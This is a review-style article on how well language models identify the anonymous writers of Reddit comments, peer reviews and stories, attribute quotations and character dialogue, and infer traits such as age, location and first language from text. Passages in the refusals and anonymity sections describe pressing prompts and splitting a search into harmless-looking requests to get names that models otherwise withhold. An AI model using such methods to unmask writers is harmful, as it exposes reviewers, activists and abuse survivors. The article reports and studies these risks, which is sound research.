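The failures on long stories are more informative. At 0.05 nats per token, the rate in the earlier worked example, 4,000 words would supply about 250 nats, more than twenty times the amount needed to pick one person from 100,000. Fable 5.2 still failed to identify the author in 17 of those 30 stories. The texts surely contained enough evidence to distinguish their authors from other people, but the model lacked the knowledge of those authors needed to use it.

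Desai and colleagues also ran Fable 5.2 five times on the Reddit comments. Its overall accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%, but its individual answers varied much more from run to run.

| Result over five runs | Share of 1,240 comments |
|---|---|
| Right every time | 25.0% |
| Right one to four times | 11.8% |
| Wrong every time | 63.2% |

The model gave the same name in all five runs for 404 comments, and that name was right for 310 of them (77%). It got 784 comments wrong in every run, but repeated the same wrong name throughout for only 94 of them. Since its wrong answers usually change between runs, a user can learn a good deal about whether to believe a name by asking again.

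A single answer also carries a useful warning sign, the model's stated confidence. The next table covers all the recent sets together.

| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Answers at 25% confidence or more | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 17% | 27% | 25% | 87% |
| Opus 5.5 | 15% | 17% | 18% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22% | 15% | 27% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14% | 11% | 16% | 52% |
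| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% | 72% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 is badly calibrated, because answers it gives with 25% confidence or more are usually right. But its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones very well. The most confident quarter of its answers contains about 80% of its correct identifications, and its accuracy on the rest is about 7%. DeepSeek's confidence is almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

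At the 25% threshold, about one answer in seven or eight names the wrong person, so Desai and colleagues go too far in concluding that the strongest model's confident answers are hardly ever wrong. The results are better at a higher threshold. Only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers were both wrong and given with a stated confidence of at least 80%, although that is a share of all its answers, not just the confident ones. These figures also depend on the mix of writers. If the model had never encountered any of the writers in a collection, every confident answer would be wrong.

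### Lists of names and double-blind review

Fable 5.2's accuracy on ICML reviews rose from 55% to 76% when the conference's public list of reviewers was added to the prompt. Both figures are uncertain by about 2 points either way. The highest possible accuracy with the list was 84%, because the remaining reviewers had opted out of it. If those reviewers are as easy to name as the rest, accuracy for reviewers on the list rose from about 55% to about 90%.

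So for most of the listed reviewers whom the model failed to name unaided, it had enough information to pick out the name once it saw it. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) found the same in a related task, in which three models attributed academic papers in eight disciplines. The models invented authors more often for papers with few citations. When they could choose from several names, their answers showed that they had mostly failed to retrieve the right name, rather than lacked the knowledge altogether. That task is closer to recalling a fact about a publication than to recognising someone's prose. Some of the gain from the ICML list also comes from ruling out everyone who did not review for the conference, rather than from easier retrieval.

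Double-blind review hides authors and reviewers from each other. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) tested whether two older open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3-70B, could identify a paper's authors. Both models' training data ended in 2023. Gloire and Mitra first let the models name authors freely, but the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. They therefore gave the models the title and abstract of a later paper and five names, one of which was the paper's last author.

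| Who chose | The four wrong names | Right first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Researchers from unrelated fields | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Researchers on similar topics | 42% |
| Llama 3-70B | Researchers on similar topics | 40% |
| Llama 3-70B | Researchers on similar topics, more closely matched | 37% |
| Graduate researchers | Researchers on similar topics | 11% |
| Chance | | 20% |

The models did about twice as well as random guessing. Gloire and Mitra emphasise that the model did nearly four times as well as people, but chance is the better baseline because the people did worse than chance. Twenty researchers judged five papers each and got 11 of the 100 answers right. Random guessing would do that badly only about once in 80 tries. The researchers also ranked the right author last far more often than guessing would. Perhaps they chose the names they had heard of, and the wrong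 candidates were better known.

The drop from 69% to 42% shows how much of the models' success came from matching a paper's topic to a researcher's field. Gloire and Mitra attribute the remaining accuracy to the way researchers frame problems. They say they excluded stylistic cues, but they did not measure or control for style, and the abstracts were still in their authors' words. The remaining accuracy could also come from finer differences in topic, since it fell again when they matched the wrong candidates more closely.

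The models that Desai and colleagues tested could name a paper's author without a list of candidates, a task Gloire and Mitra had given up on. Fable 5.2 named a co-author of 46% of new papers, and of 57% of those that Pangram did not label as AI-generated. It had the full text, not just an abstract, so better models don't fully explain the difference from the earlier results.

### Exposure decides who is recognisable

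The best predictor of success in the study by Desai and colleagues is how much of a writer's work the model is likely to have seen. Nobody outside the AI companies can look this up, so the researchers estimated it from public data. For Reddit users, they counted posts and comments in the same forum from June 2025 to May 2026. For fiction writers, they added up their books' ratings on Goodreads.

| Writer's public activity | Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
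|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit: none | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| Reddit: 1–50 posts and comments | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| Reddit: 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| Reddit: 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| Reddit: more than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |
| Fiction: no Goodreads profile | 71 | 4% | 0% |
| Fiction: fewer than 100 ratings | 39 | 18% | 3% |
| Fiction: 100–999 | 34 | 24% | 9% |
| Fiction: 1,000–10,000 | 28 | 50% | 21% |
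| Fiction: more than 10,000 | 34 | 100% | 91% |

Fable 5.2 named the author of every story by a writer with more than 10,000 ratings, but that group has only 24 writers, and five of them wrote 15 of the 34 stories. The lower rows for Reddit are more surprising. People with 51 to 200 posts and comments in one forum are not famous in the ordinary sense, yet the model named the username for a third of their comments.

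Gloire and Mitra reach a different conclusion about prominence. They compared each paper's most published author with its least published one and found that the models did about equally well on both. When the models narrowed five names to about two, the right one was among them 54% of the time for the most published authors and 52% for the least published. A random pair out of five would include it 40% of the time. The models did so little better than chance with either group that a large effect of prominence could hardly have appeared. They could also have identified the least published author without knowing anything about that person, for instance by ruling out any of the other four names they associated with a different specialism.

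### Asking the model whom it knows

Desai and colleagues found that a model's rating of its familiarity with a writer predicts whether it will identify them better than Goodreads ratings or post counts, which are crude measures that most writers lack. They gave a model only a person's name or username, asked how familiar it was with that person on a scale from 0 to 3, and averaged two replies. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each identified between 1% and 4% of the texts by writers they rated 0, and around 60% of those by writers they rated 3. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 named none of the reviewers it rated 0 and correctly identified who wrote 76% of the reviews by those it rated 3.

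For Reddit, the researchers compared how well the familiarity rating and the number of posts predicted whether the model identified an account. They used AUC, the probability that an identified account has a higher value than an unidentified one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Opus 5.5's rating scored 0.89 and the number of posts 0.78. Among accounts with similar activity, Opus 5.5 identified 17% to 56% of those it rated as familiar and at most 14% of the others. One model's rating also predicted another's success. Gemini 4 Argon correctly attributed 53% of the stories by authors whom Opus 5.5 rated as familiar, and one of the 133 stories by other authors.

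The rating works less well in some places, and a low rating does not guarantee that an author is safe from identification. More than half of Argon's correct answers on Reddit were accounts it had given an average rating below 1.5. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer in 6 of 16 Nature-family reviews by people it had also rated below 1.5. A name alone gives a model very little information, and a common name could belong to many people. A specialist argument about a particular method may enable a model to identify a researcher it would not recognise from the name alone.

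The ratings do not prove that exposure causes recognition, either. Nobody can check them against the real training data, and the nearest substitute gave a weaker result. Desai and colleagues searched Dolma, an open collection of training text, for each ICML reviewer's name near the name of a machine-learning conference. How often the two appeared together correlated at 0.31 with the share of that reviewer's reviews that Fable 5.2 got right. That is modest, though higher than the correlations for number of papers (0.13) and citations (0.11).

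A model may also know a person through what others have written about them, which would raise the rating without teaching the model how the person writes. The rating and the identification both depend on the model having stored the name, so they should correlate to some extent regardless of why the model stored it. An experiment that added known amounts of a writer's work to a model's training data would settle the question of cause. The available evidence is correlational, though the correlations all have the same sign and the differences are large.

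### Thinking for longer

Recent models can reason at length before answering, and users can set the level of effort. Desai and colleagues tested the effect using 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts, chosen to cover every level of familiarity. The first four columns of figures give Fable 5.2's accuracy at each level of effort, over all its valid answers.

| Familiarity rating | Low | Medium | High | Maximum | Gain on the same accounts |
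|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar (0–0.5) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% | +8 points |
| A little familiar (0.75–1.5) | 8% | 7% | 18% | 38% | +36 points |
| Moderately familiar (1.75–2.5) | 70% | 72% | 71% | 85% | +12 points |
| Very familiar (2.75–3) | 88% | 90% | 90% | 89% | −1 point |

In the paper, accuracy on the slightly familiar accounts rose from 8.0% at low effort to 38.2% at maximum, counting all valid answers. These two percentages may cover different accounts, because the model sometimes gave no answer at one of the levels. The last column uses only the 19 accounts with valid answers at both the lowest and the highest effort. Accuracy on those rose from 8.4% to 44.2%, a gain of 35.8 points. This second comparison is fairer, but 19 accounts are too few to measure the gain precisely.

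Opus 5.5 and Argon also gained most on slightly familiar accounts, by 21 and 12 points. Fable 5.2 had little room to improve on very familiar accounts because it was already right about nine times in ten. Desai and colleagues compare the pattern to factual questions, where reasoning helps models recall rare facts more than popular ones. On this view, the model already holds a weak association between the comment and the username, which it can't retrieve immediately but can with more reasoning.

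On Gloire and Mitra's task, by contrast, more deliberation lowered accuracy. The share of correct first choices fell to 35% when one of their models revised the other's ranking over several rounds. The prompt already listed the candidates, so there was no name to retrieve, and the abstract offered no further evidence. This would fit the idea that reasoning helps mainly with retrieval. But the models were about two years older, and revising another model's answer is not the same as thinking longer about one's own.

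The main results for Fable 5.2 come from runs at high effort, not maximum effort, so at least on Reddit they understate what the model can do for someone willing to pay for more computation.

### Refusals

The models rarely refused to name an author through the API. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, for under 2% of documents. If replies that called the author "anonymous" are included, they gave no name for 6% to 7%. Most of those replies cited a lack of evidence, and fewer than a third of Fable 5.2's mentioned privacy or the harm of naming the wrong person.

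The same model gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when run through Claude Code, compared with 14 through the API. To investigate, Desai and colleagues took 500 Reddit comments, with familiar users over-represented, and also tried a short prompt that only asked which Reddit user had written the comment.

| Prompt | Route | Named someone | Named the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
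| Full | API | 480 | 181 |
| Full | Claude Code | 291 | 145 |
| Short | API | 296 | 157 |
| Short | Claude Code | 34 | 22 |

The usual reason for refusing was that a wrong name could harm somebody. It is unclear why the route mattered so much, since the researchers had replaced Claude Code's instructions with their own and turned off its tools. Volunteers also used different routes and wordings, which may help explain why they got such different results from the same model.

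When a prompt presses Fable 5.2 for an answer, most of the names it adds are wrong, so its statements that it can't identify a writer are mostly true. In the API rows, the full prompt produced 184 more names than the short one, but only 24 more correct ones. On 500 public reviews, it produced 148 more names and 6 more correct ones.

### What this means for anonymity

Desai and colleagues conclude that leaving a text unsigned no longer reliably protects the identity of people who have published a lot online. Deleting old posts does not remove them from models already trained on them, and having an AI paraphrase a text only partly lowers the risk. They expect the problem to grow, because Fable 5.2 identified who wrote nearly twice as many Reddit comments as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. They told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publication, and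 suggest that companies could train models to refuse more often when asked to identify who wrote a text.

Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, reported these findings to philosophers, whose journals also use anonymous review. The ICML figure may not apply to them, because machine-learning researchers post almost everything they write online. The public reviews come from other disciplines, so they are a better guide. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 39% of the public reviews that Pangram did not label as AI-generated. Even at that rate, a reviewer in such a field who has published a lot could not count on remaining anonymous.

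The study's ethics statement also mentions whistleblowers, activists and survivors of abuse. The measurements are more reassuring for those who have written little in public. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 2% of comments by Reddit users with no recent activity in the forum and 4% of stories by authors without a Goodreads profile. A search that pieces together their biography is a greater threat to such people. Lermen and colleagues, who ran searches of this kind, doubt that refusals could prevent them, because their system divides the work into summarising, searching and ranking requests that each look harmless.

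## Quotations and lines spoken by characters

A quotation is far shorter than a review or a story, and people repeat it with the speaker's name attached. A model that identifies the speaker of a line may have recognised the speaker's style, or it may have memorised the line after seeing it many times. Memorisation is usually the likelier explanation for real people, but the two are harder to separate for fictional characters, because one author usually writes all the dialogue and the plot often reveals who is speaking.

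### Quotations from real people

*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriBench, a set of short quotations for testing whether models credit some groups of authors more readily than others. The quotations were drawn from a collection of 500,000 in which 82% of the authors were White and 64% were men. The White men were also better known than the Black women, with about three times as many Google results for their names.

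Berman and colleagues controlled for fame, which they measured as the logarithm of the number of Google results for an author's name. Black women were the smallest group, so the researchers matched each Black woman with a Black man, a White woman and a White man of similar fame, and took the same number of quotations from each of the four. This produced 7,964 quotations by 2,968 people. A second set of 7,656 quotations matches Asian, Black, Latino and White authors in the same way.

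They then tested 11 models on open-world naming, all but one with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, at roughly 25% to 27% on the first set and 21% to 23% on the second. At least six models stayed below 10%. Accuracy rose with fame, as it does for whole texts. Reasoning might have raised these scores, since Desai and colleagues found that it helped most with writers a model had only partial knowledge of.

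The quotations run from 5 to 30 words, so style can contribute very little. At 0.05 nats per token, the rate in the earlier worked example, a 30-word quotation supplies about 2 nats. This multiplies the odds for an author by about seven, a small gain when there are thousands of quotable people. Memory can contribute more, because the quotations often appear online with their authors' names. Berman and colleagues searched Google for the exact words of 3,188 quotations together with the author's name, and the median number of results was between 30 and 36 in every group. AttriBench is therefore mainly a test of recall. Berman and colleagues point out that a model could also succeed by reasoning that a line is the sort of thing a particular author would have said, but they did not measure how often this happens.

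### Whom the models leave out

Every model was most accurate on White men in the first set, and for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the lead over any other group was about ten points. Accuracy was lowest for Black women. In the second set, nine of the 11 models were at least twice as accurate for White authors as for Asian or Latino ones. The cause of the gap is still unknown. The search for exact quotations does not explain it, because Black women's lines appeared beside their names about as often as White men's did. Google's counts are rough, but name counts in Dolma, the open training collection, ranked the authors' fame similarly.

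Berman and colleagues also asked the models to summarise briefly the context in which each quotation was written. They call it suppression when the reply leaves the author out. For example, GPT-5.1 correctly named Alice Walker when asked who wrote one quotation, but did not mention her when summarising its context.

A model may also leave out an author because it can't identify them. To rule this out, Berman and colleagues repeated the request with the author's name in the prompt, alongside four similar quotations and their authors. The table shows the share of replies that named nobody and, for prompts that included the name, the share that failed to give the right one.

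| Model | Name in prompt? | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | No | 47% | 60% | 60% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | 4% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 54% | 66% | 67% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No | 29% | 41% | 37% | 42% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 15% | 21% | 21% | 26% |

For GPT-5.1 and Claude, the gap in this set almost disappeared when the prompt contained the author's name, which suggests that it came mostly from which authors they could recall. Llama 4 Maverick still had a gap of ten points, which a failure to recall the authors can't explain. GPT-5.1 also still had a gap in the second set, where it failed to give the supplied name for 12% of quotations by Asian authors and 4% of those by White authors.

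Leaving the author out was often the better choice. GPT-5.1 named nobody in about 58% of its summaries for the first set and the right person in 13%, so more than two-thirds of the names it volunteered were wrong. Kimi K2.5 had done worse than GPT-5.1 when asked directly, but in these summaries it named the right author more often (16%) and also volunteered many more wrong names. Whether a name appears in an answer depends on how readily a model offers one as well as on its knowledge.

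### What models remember of novels

Published fiction poses the same problem of memory, and in *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) devised the name-cloze test to measure it. They took passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one character's name and no other names, hid that name, and asked the model to supply it. In a passage from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, the narrator curses somebody for not giving her a biography of the man she is about to interview, and GPT-4 correctly answered "Kate".

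The test used 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020. Always answering "Mary" would be right 0.6% of the time. One of the researchers took the test using only the passages and got none right.

| Book or group of books | GPT-4 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98% | 82% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76% | 43% |
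| *Pride and Prejudice* | 62% | 13% |
| Novels before 1923, average | 24% | 7% |
| Science fiction and fantasy, average | 24% | 11% |
| Bestsellers since 1924, average | 3% | 2% |
| Novels by Black authors, average | 2% | 1% |

GPT-4 tended to score higher on books whose phrases appear more often on the web. The correlation between its scores and the number of Google results was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones. When GPT-4 guessed a name wrongly, it was about four times as likely to give a name typical of the books it had memorised best as one typical of those it had memorised least.

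A model can score highly without remembering the text word for word. If it recognises a passage as part of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, it can answer "Alice" and will probably be right, since hers is by far the most common name in the book. It could recognise the book by its style, its events or its exact words. The test does show that a model can supply the names in some novels with almost no help from the passage, so correctly identifying speakers in those novels is weak evidence that the model recognises their voices.

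### Finding the speaker in a novel

Quotation attribution is the task of deciding which character speaks each line of dialogue in a novel, with the narration included. Sometimes the narrator names the speaker, as in "said Mrs. Bennet". With a tag such as "said he", the reader has to work out who "he" is. Many lines have no tag, so the reader has to follow whose turn it is to speak.

*Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Epure and colleagues, 2024) tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 28 English novels and compared it with BookNLP+, a specialised program trained for the task. Llama 3 received long passages with numbered quotations and a list of the characters.

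| Novels | BookNLP+ | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 22 novels, speaker labels released in 2022 | 78.5% | 90.6% |
| 6 novels, speaker labels released after Llama's training data ended | 79.2% | 88.5% |
| 1 novel published after Llama's training data ended | 98.5% | 97.9% |

Llama's advantage on the older novels came from lines whose tags didn't name the speaker. It scored 89% on such lines in the first 22 novels, compared with 69% for BookNLP+.

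Most of these novels are classics, so Michel and colleagues checked whether the model was remembering them. The name-cloze test was little use because Llama 3 8B averaged only 4% and scored zero on *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, where GPT-4 had scored 42%. They therefore replaced the speaker's name in a passage with one that doesn't appear in the book, told the model the title and author, and asked who was speaking. If Mrs. Bennet were changed to Mrs. Carter, for example, the answer "Mrs. Carter" would show that the model was using the passage, while "Mrs. Bennet" would show that it was using memory.

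Llama attributed quotations more accurately in novels where it gave the substituted name more often (correlation 0.52). How often it gave the original name was almost unrelated to its overall accuracy (0.09). Michel and colleagues conclude that memory is not the main reason for the model's success, but warn that larger models might rely on it more.

The results with swapped names support this conclusion better than the results on the new novel do. BookNLP+ gained nearly 20 points on that novel, so the book must have been unusually easy, and Llama's lead disappeared. This may have happened because scores were too high to allow a lead, or because memory had produced part of the lead on the classics, and one easy novel isn't enough to tell which.

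A model can find the speaker by following pronouns and turns in the dialogue, even if it has no memory of the text. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) reports 94.5% accuracy for a smaller kind of model that considers many quotations together in one long stretch of text. The paper's analysis suggests that the model did better on difficult lines because it tracked which distant name a pronoun refers to. High accuracy on this task is therefore poor evidence that a model recognises how particular characters talk.

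### One author, many voices

Identifying the speaker is harder without the narration, because all the characters in a novel share their author's writing habits. Burrows, who devised Delta, showed in 1987 that Jane Austen's characters differ in their use of very common words. He and Hugh Craig later concluded that "The diversity of styles within an author always remains within bounds." A method that can tell Austen from Dickens may therefore have much less evidence for telling Elizabeth Bennet from one of her sisters.

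The content of characters' lines can distinguish them instead. In *From stage to page*, Šeļa, Nagy and colleagues (2023) point out that when Mary talks to John, she is likely to say "John" and unlikely to say "Mary". A program could tell the two apart from this alone. The researchers measured how much the speech of 3,301 characters differed from that of the rest of the cast, in Shakespeare's plays and in plays in French, German and Russian. Shakespeare's most distinctive character was Captain Fluellen in *Henry V*, whose Welsh accent turns "Black Prince" into "Plack Prince". Few characters have such a marker. Leading characters were less distinctive than minor ones, partly because they set the style of the whole play.

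In *Distinguishing Fictional Voices*, Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024) tested characters' voices in the same 28 novels without the narration. They turned a character's lines from one chapter into an embedding and measured whether it was closer to that character's lines in the other chapters than to other characters' lines. They then tried to match the chapter's lines to single quotations. The scores are AUCs, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

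| Embedding | What it mainly captures | Pooled lines | Single quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | Meaning | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| STEL | Style | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| LUAR | Style and content | 0.82 | 0.54 |

With about 20 lines, the mixed embedding separated characters well. On single quotations, no embedding did much better than chance. STEL's low score may be due more to the tool than to the novels. It was trained on Reddit posts, where it learned mostly punctuation, capital letters and the spelling of contractions, which vary little between characters in a published novel. LUAR's score can't be attributed to voice alone, because the lines still show what the characters care about and include the names of the people they address.

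Plays allow a tighter comparison, because characters in the same scene share an author and are usually discussing the same thing. *Improving Quotation Attribution with Fictional Character Embeddings* (Michel, Epure and colleagues, 2024) compared characters only with others in the same scene. An embedding trained on such scenes scored 0.82 on plays left out of that training, while the meaning-based embedding scored 0.72.

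This is the best evidence here that characters have measurable voices within one author's work, but it doesn't measure style alone. The researchers randomly split each character's lines in a scene and matched one half to the other, so both halves came from the same conversation. A messenger describing a battle, for example, would mention it in both halves. The score of 0.72 from meaning suggests that such cues still helped. As in the tests with candidate lists, the model doesn't need to know the character beforehand.

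### Guessing who is speaking in a script

*TVShowGuess* (Sang, Mou and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models could identify the main characters in scripts of five American television series, including *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, with their names replaced by labels. The models had been trained on other scenes from the same series. The best model averaged 75% correct, where chance was 37%. A person who hadn't watched the seasons in question correctly identified 99% of the characters in *Friends* and 90% of those in *The Big Bang Theory*.

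Two researchers then recorded what evidence was needed to identify each of 318 characters. Some needed more than one kind.

| Evidence | *Friends* | *The Big Bang Theory* |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic style | 0.7% | 9.9% |
| Personality | 7.3% | 21.9% |
| Facts, such as jobs and relationships | 20.5% | 33.1% |
| Memory of earlier events | 36.4% | 27.2% |
| Background given in the scene | 33.1% | 12.6% |
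| Another speaker uses the name | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Elimination of the other characters | 8.6% | 22.5% |

By this count, voice hardly matters in *Friends*, but the count covers only what two careful readers relied on, and a model may use cues they passed over. A simpler model that saw only a character's own lines, with no stage directions or replies, still scored 70%. This doesn't show that the model used style, because those lines contain plenty of facts about jobs and relationships, but it does show that most of what the models needed was in the character's own words.

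If the test were repeated with a current model, the model might again answer from memory, since the scripts came from a public website. *Reasoning LLM Improves Speaker Recognition in Long-form TV Dramas* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded voices and video as well as subtitles to identify speakers, so its results also can't show how well a model recognises characters from text alone.

In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a line by a named character and the reply to it, then asked which of four characters, each described in a profile, had replied. They chose wrong answers whose profiles resembled the right one, and discarded every case in which another model had been more than 50% confident of the right answer. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 69% of cases correctly. People scored 91% on a sample of cases that DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong.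 Because the selection made the test unusually hard for models, 69% is not a fair estimate of their accuracy on ordinary dialogue.

In one passage, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and the reply tells Harry that he is getting obsessed with Malfoy. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a 75% chance of being the speaker and Ron, the correct answer, 10%. Its explanation was that the measured tone suited Hermione better than the more reactive Ron. If that explanation is accurate, the model relied more on how each character usually talks than on the plain clue in Harry's thoughts. It also failed to recall a line from one of the most widely read series in the world, so fame doesn't guarantee that a model will answer from memory.

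### New lines for known characters

A model can't recognise a line from memory if the line has never been published. In *When Harry Meets Superman* (2025) and *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a language model writes new dialogue for film characters, and a judge then picks the speaker's biography from three. In the 2026 study, the two wrong biographies resemble the right one, and the judge is a Llama model trained separately for this task. The 2025 study also used human judges and sometimes hid the other speaker's lines or biography.

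These designs prevent the judge from recalling the line, but they introduce other clues. A model writes the dialogue to express a biography, so facts from the biography can reach the judge through the dialogue. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* also measures the overlap of rare words, and reports cases in which identification improved without any such overlap. Shared rare words therefore don't explain all of the improvement, but more general content still could. The judge is also given the biographies, so it doesn't need prior knowledge of the characters. And since a model writes the lines, a success could reflect that model's version of a character more than the voice a screenwriter created.

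Removing a character's name is another partial remedy. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) gives the character that a model plays an anonymous label instead of a name, so the model has to rely on the description it is given. But the other characters keep their names, and a model told that it is talking to Ron and Hermione can probably guess who it is playing. The test also measures how well a model plays a character, not whether it recognises one.

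Swapped names, comparisons within a scene and newly written dialogue each remove one source of help. An experiment could remove them all by giving a model new lines that people wrote for characters it already knows, without names or plot, but none of these experiments does so. *The Recognizability of Individual Creative Styles Within and Across Domains* (2013) reports a comparable test with human readers and real authors. Creative-writing students named the famous writers of passages they had not read before 37% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

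To test whether a model recognises a character's voice or the writer's style, several writers could each write the same scene for several well-known characters. If the model named the right character whoever had written the lines, it would be recognising something that belongs to the character. Confusing characters written by the same person would show that the writer's style was affecting its answers. The scenes would also have to leave out catchphrases, which a model can link to a name without any wider sense of how the character talks. Long-running television series already provide some of the material for such a test, because several writers usually share each character and new episodes can appear after a model's training has ended. Researchers would still have to remove references to the jobs, relationships and running jokes that identify most of the speakers.

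## What models infer about writers they cannot name

Most people have published too little for a model to recognise their work, but an unsigned text may still show its writer's age, location or first language. Researchers call inferring such traits author profiling. Profiling writers a model doesn't know is also one way to test the persona account. Claude may have been profiling when it attributed writing by Kelsey Piper's friends to other members of their circle.

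### Reddit comments and dating profiles

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave nine language models 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight traits of the writers. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three was right 95.2% of the time. Its accuracy was 98% for sex, 93% for place of birth, 92% for relationship status, 86% for location, 78% for age, 72% for occupation, 68% for education and 63% for income. In one example, a commuter complains about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre.

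The answers counted as correct in this test were the researchers' own judgements, which the users had not confirmed. The researchers could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web in the hardest cases. GPT-4 had only the comments, so its agreement with the researchers is impressive, and it worked about 240 times faster at a hundredth of the cost. But the score covers only the 1,066 traits that the researchers felt fairly sure about, roughly a quarter of the 4,160 possible (eight for each of 520 people), so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 could infer 85% of a typical user's traits.

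GPT-4 also did well on a test with independent labels. Given 100 tweets by each of 1,900 people, it identified the writer's gender 90% of the time. The best entry in a 2018 competition, which was trained for the task, had scored 82% on a similar sample.

*Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 LessWrong post, used profiles from the dating site OKCupid, whose users had stated their own traits. GPT-3.5 Turbo read about 300 words by each person.

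| Trait | Always giving the commonest answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 86% |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% |
| College education | 56% | 79% |
| Age (30 and under, or older) | 53% | 66% |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% |

On sexuality, the model did much worse than a program that always answered "straight". Since only 7% of the writers were not straight, it must have wrongly labelled straight writers as gay or bisexual in at least a quarter of all the profiles.

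The closest successors to these tests still use GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, studied 208 Reddit users who had displayed their age and sex beside their usernames. They removed comments that stated either one directly, and their system then got age right for 81% of users and sex for 89%. Giving GPT-4o a user's whole history was more accurate, but seven histories were too long for it to process. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) tested the newer GPT-5.2 on conversations and also found that accuracy depended on the attribute.

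### Personality

Personality is harder to infer, and researchers usually have nothing better than self-report questionnaires to check it against. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) summarises two earlier studies in which GPT models estimated traits such as extraversion from people's writing. The estimates correlated with questionnaire scores at about 0.25 to 0.40. Even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation in those scores.

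In newer studies, models judge people about as accurately as friends and family do, but that is still only modestly accurate. University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell* describes a study, *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026), in which models predicted personality at least as accurately as close friends and family. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, models rated people's mental health from a few minutes of speech, and the ratings correlated with self-reports at 0.42. Ratings by people who know the person typically reach 0.43 to 0.45.

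Results also depend on the scoring method. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compared several ways of scoring written answers, and models not trained for the task did worst.

### How much comes from style

A model may be finding a writer's traits in explicit statements instead of inferring them. Several groups tested for this by removing names, places or other giveaways from the text. Two of the tests concern a writer's first language. *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition* (Uluslu, Kew and colleagues, 2025) used English essays by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (Uluslu, Gales and colleagues, 2026) used essays by speakers of nine languages and masked names, nationalities, places and foreign words throughout.

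| Trait and model | What the researchers changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, GPT-3.5 | Dropped profiles with words that reveal gender | 90% | 88% |
| Location, GPT-4 | Removed names, places, organisations, dates and numbers | 86% | 55% |
| First of four languages, Llama 3.3 70B | Removed names, places and organisations | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| First of nine languages, GPT-4o | Had people correct the errors | 89% | 85% |
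| First of nine languages, GPT-4o | Had a model correct the grammar freely | 89% | 65% |
| First of nine languages, GPT-4o | Had a model paraphrase the essay | 89% | 29% |

(The Llama figures are F1 scores, the others accuracy.)

Text stripped of explicit statements still contains clues in its content as well as its style. The tool that Staab and colleagues used would delete "Melbourne" but not "hook turn", so much of the remaining 55% accuracy for location probably came from local knowledge. Khan and colleagues' system shows how much a model can infer from content. It converts a user's posts into a network of people, places, activities and their relationships, and GPT-4o answers from that network, which contains little of the user's own phrasing. The evidence it cited for age or sex typically came from about 3% of a user's posts. This suggests that the evidence was content, because habits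 of style should appear in most posts, although a system built this way could hardly have cited punctuation or rhythm.

Models may rely more on style to infer gender. GPT-3.5 identified students' gender 80% of the time even when they wrote essays on set topics. The students could still choose different examples and opinions, so content may also have helped.

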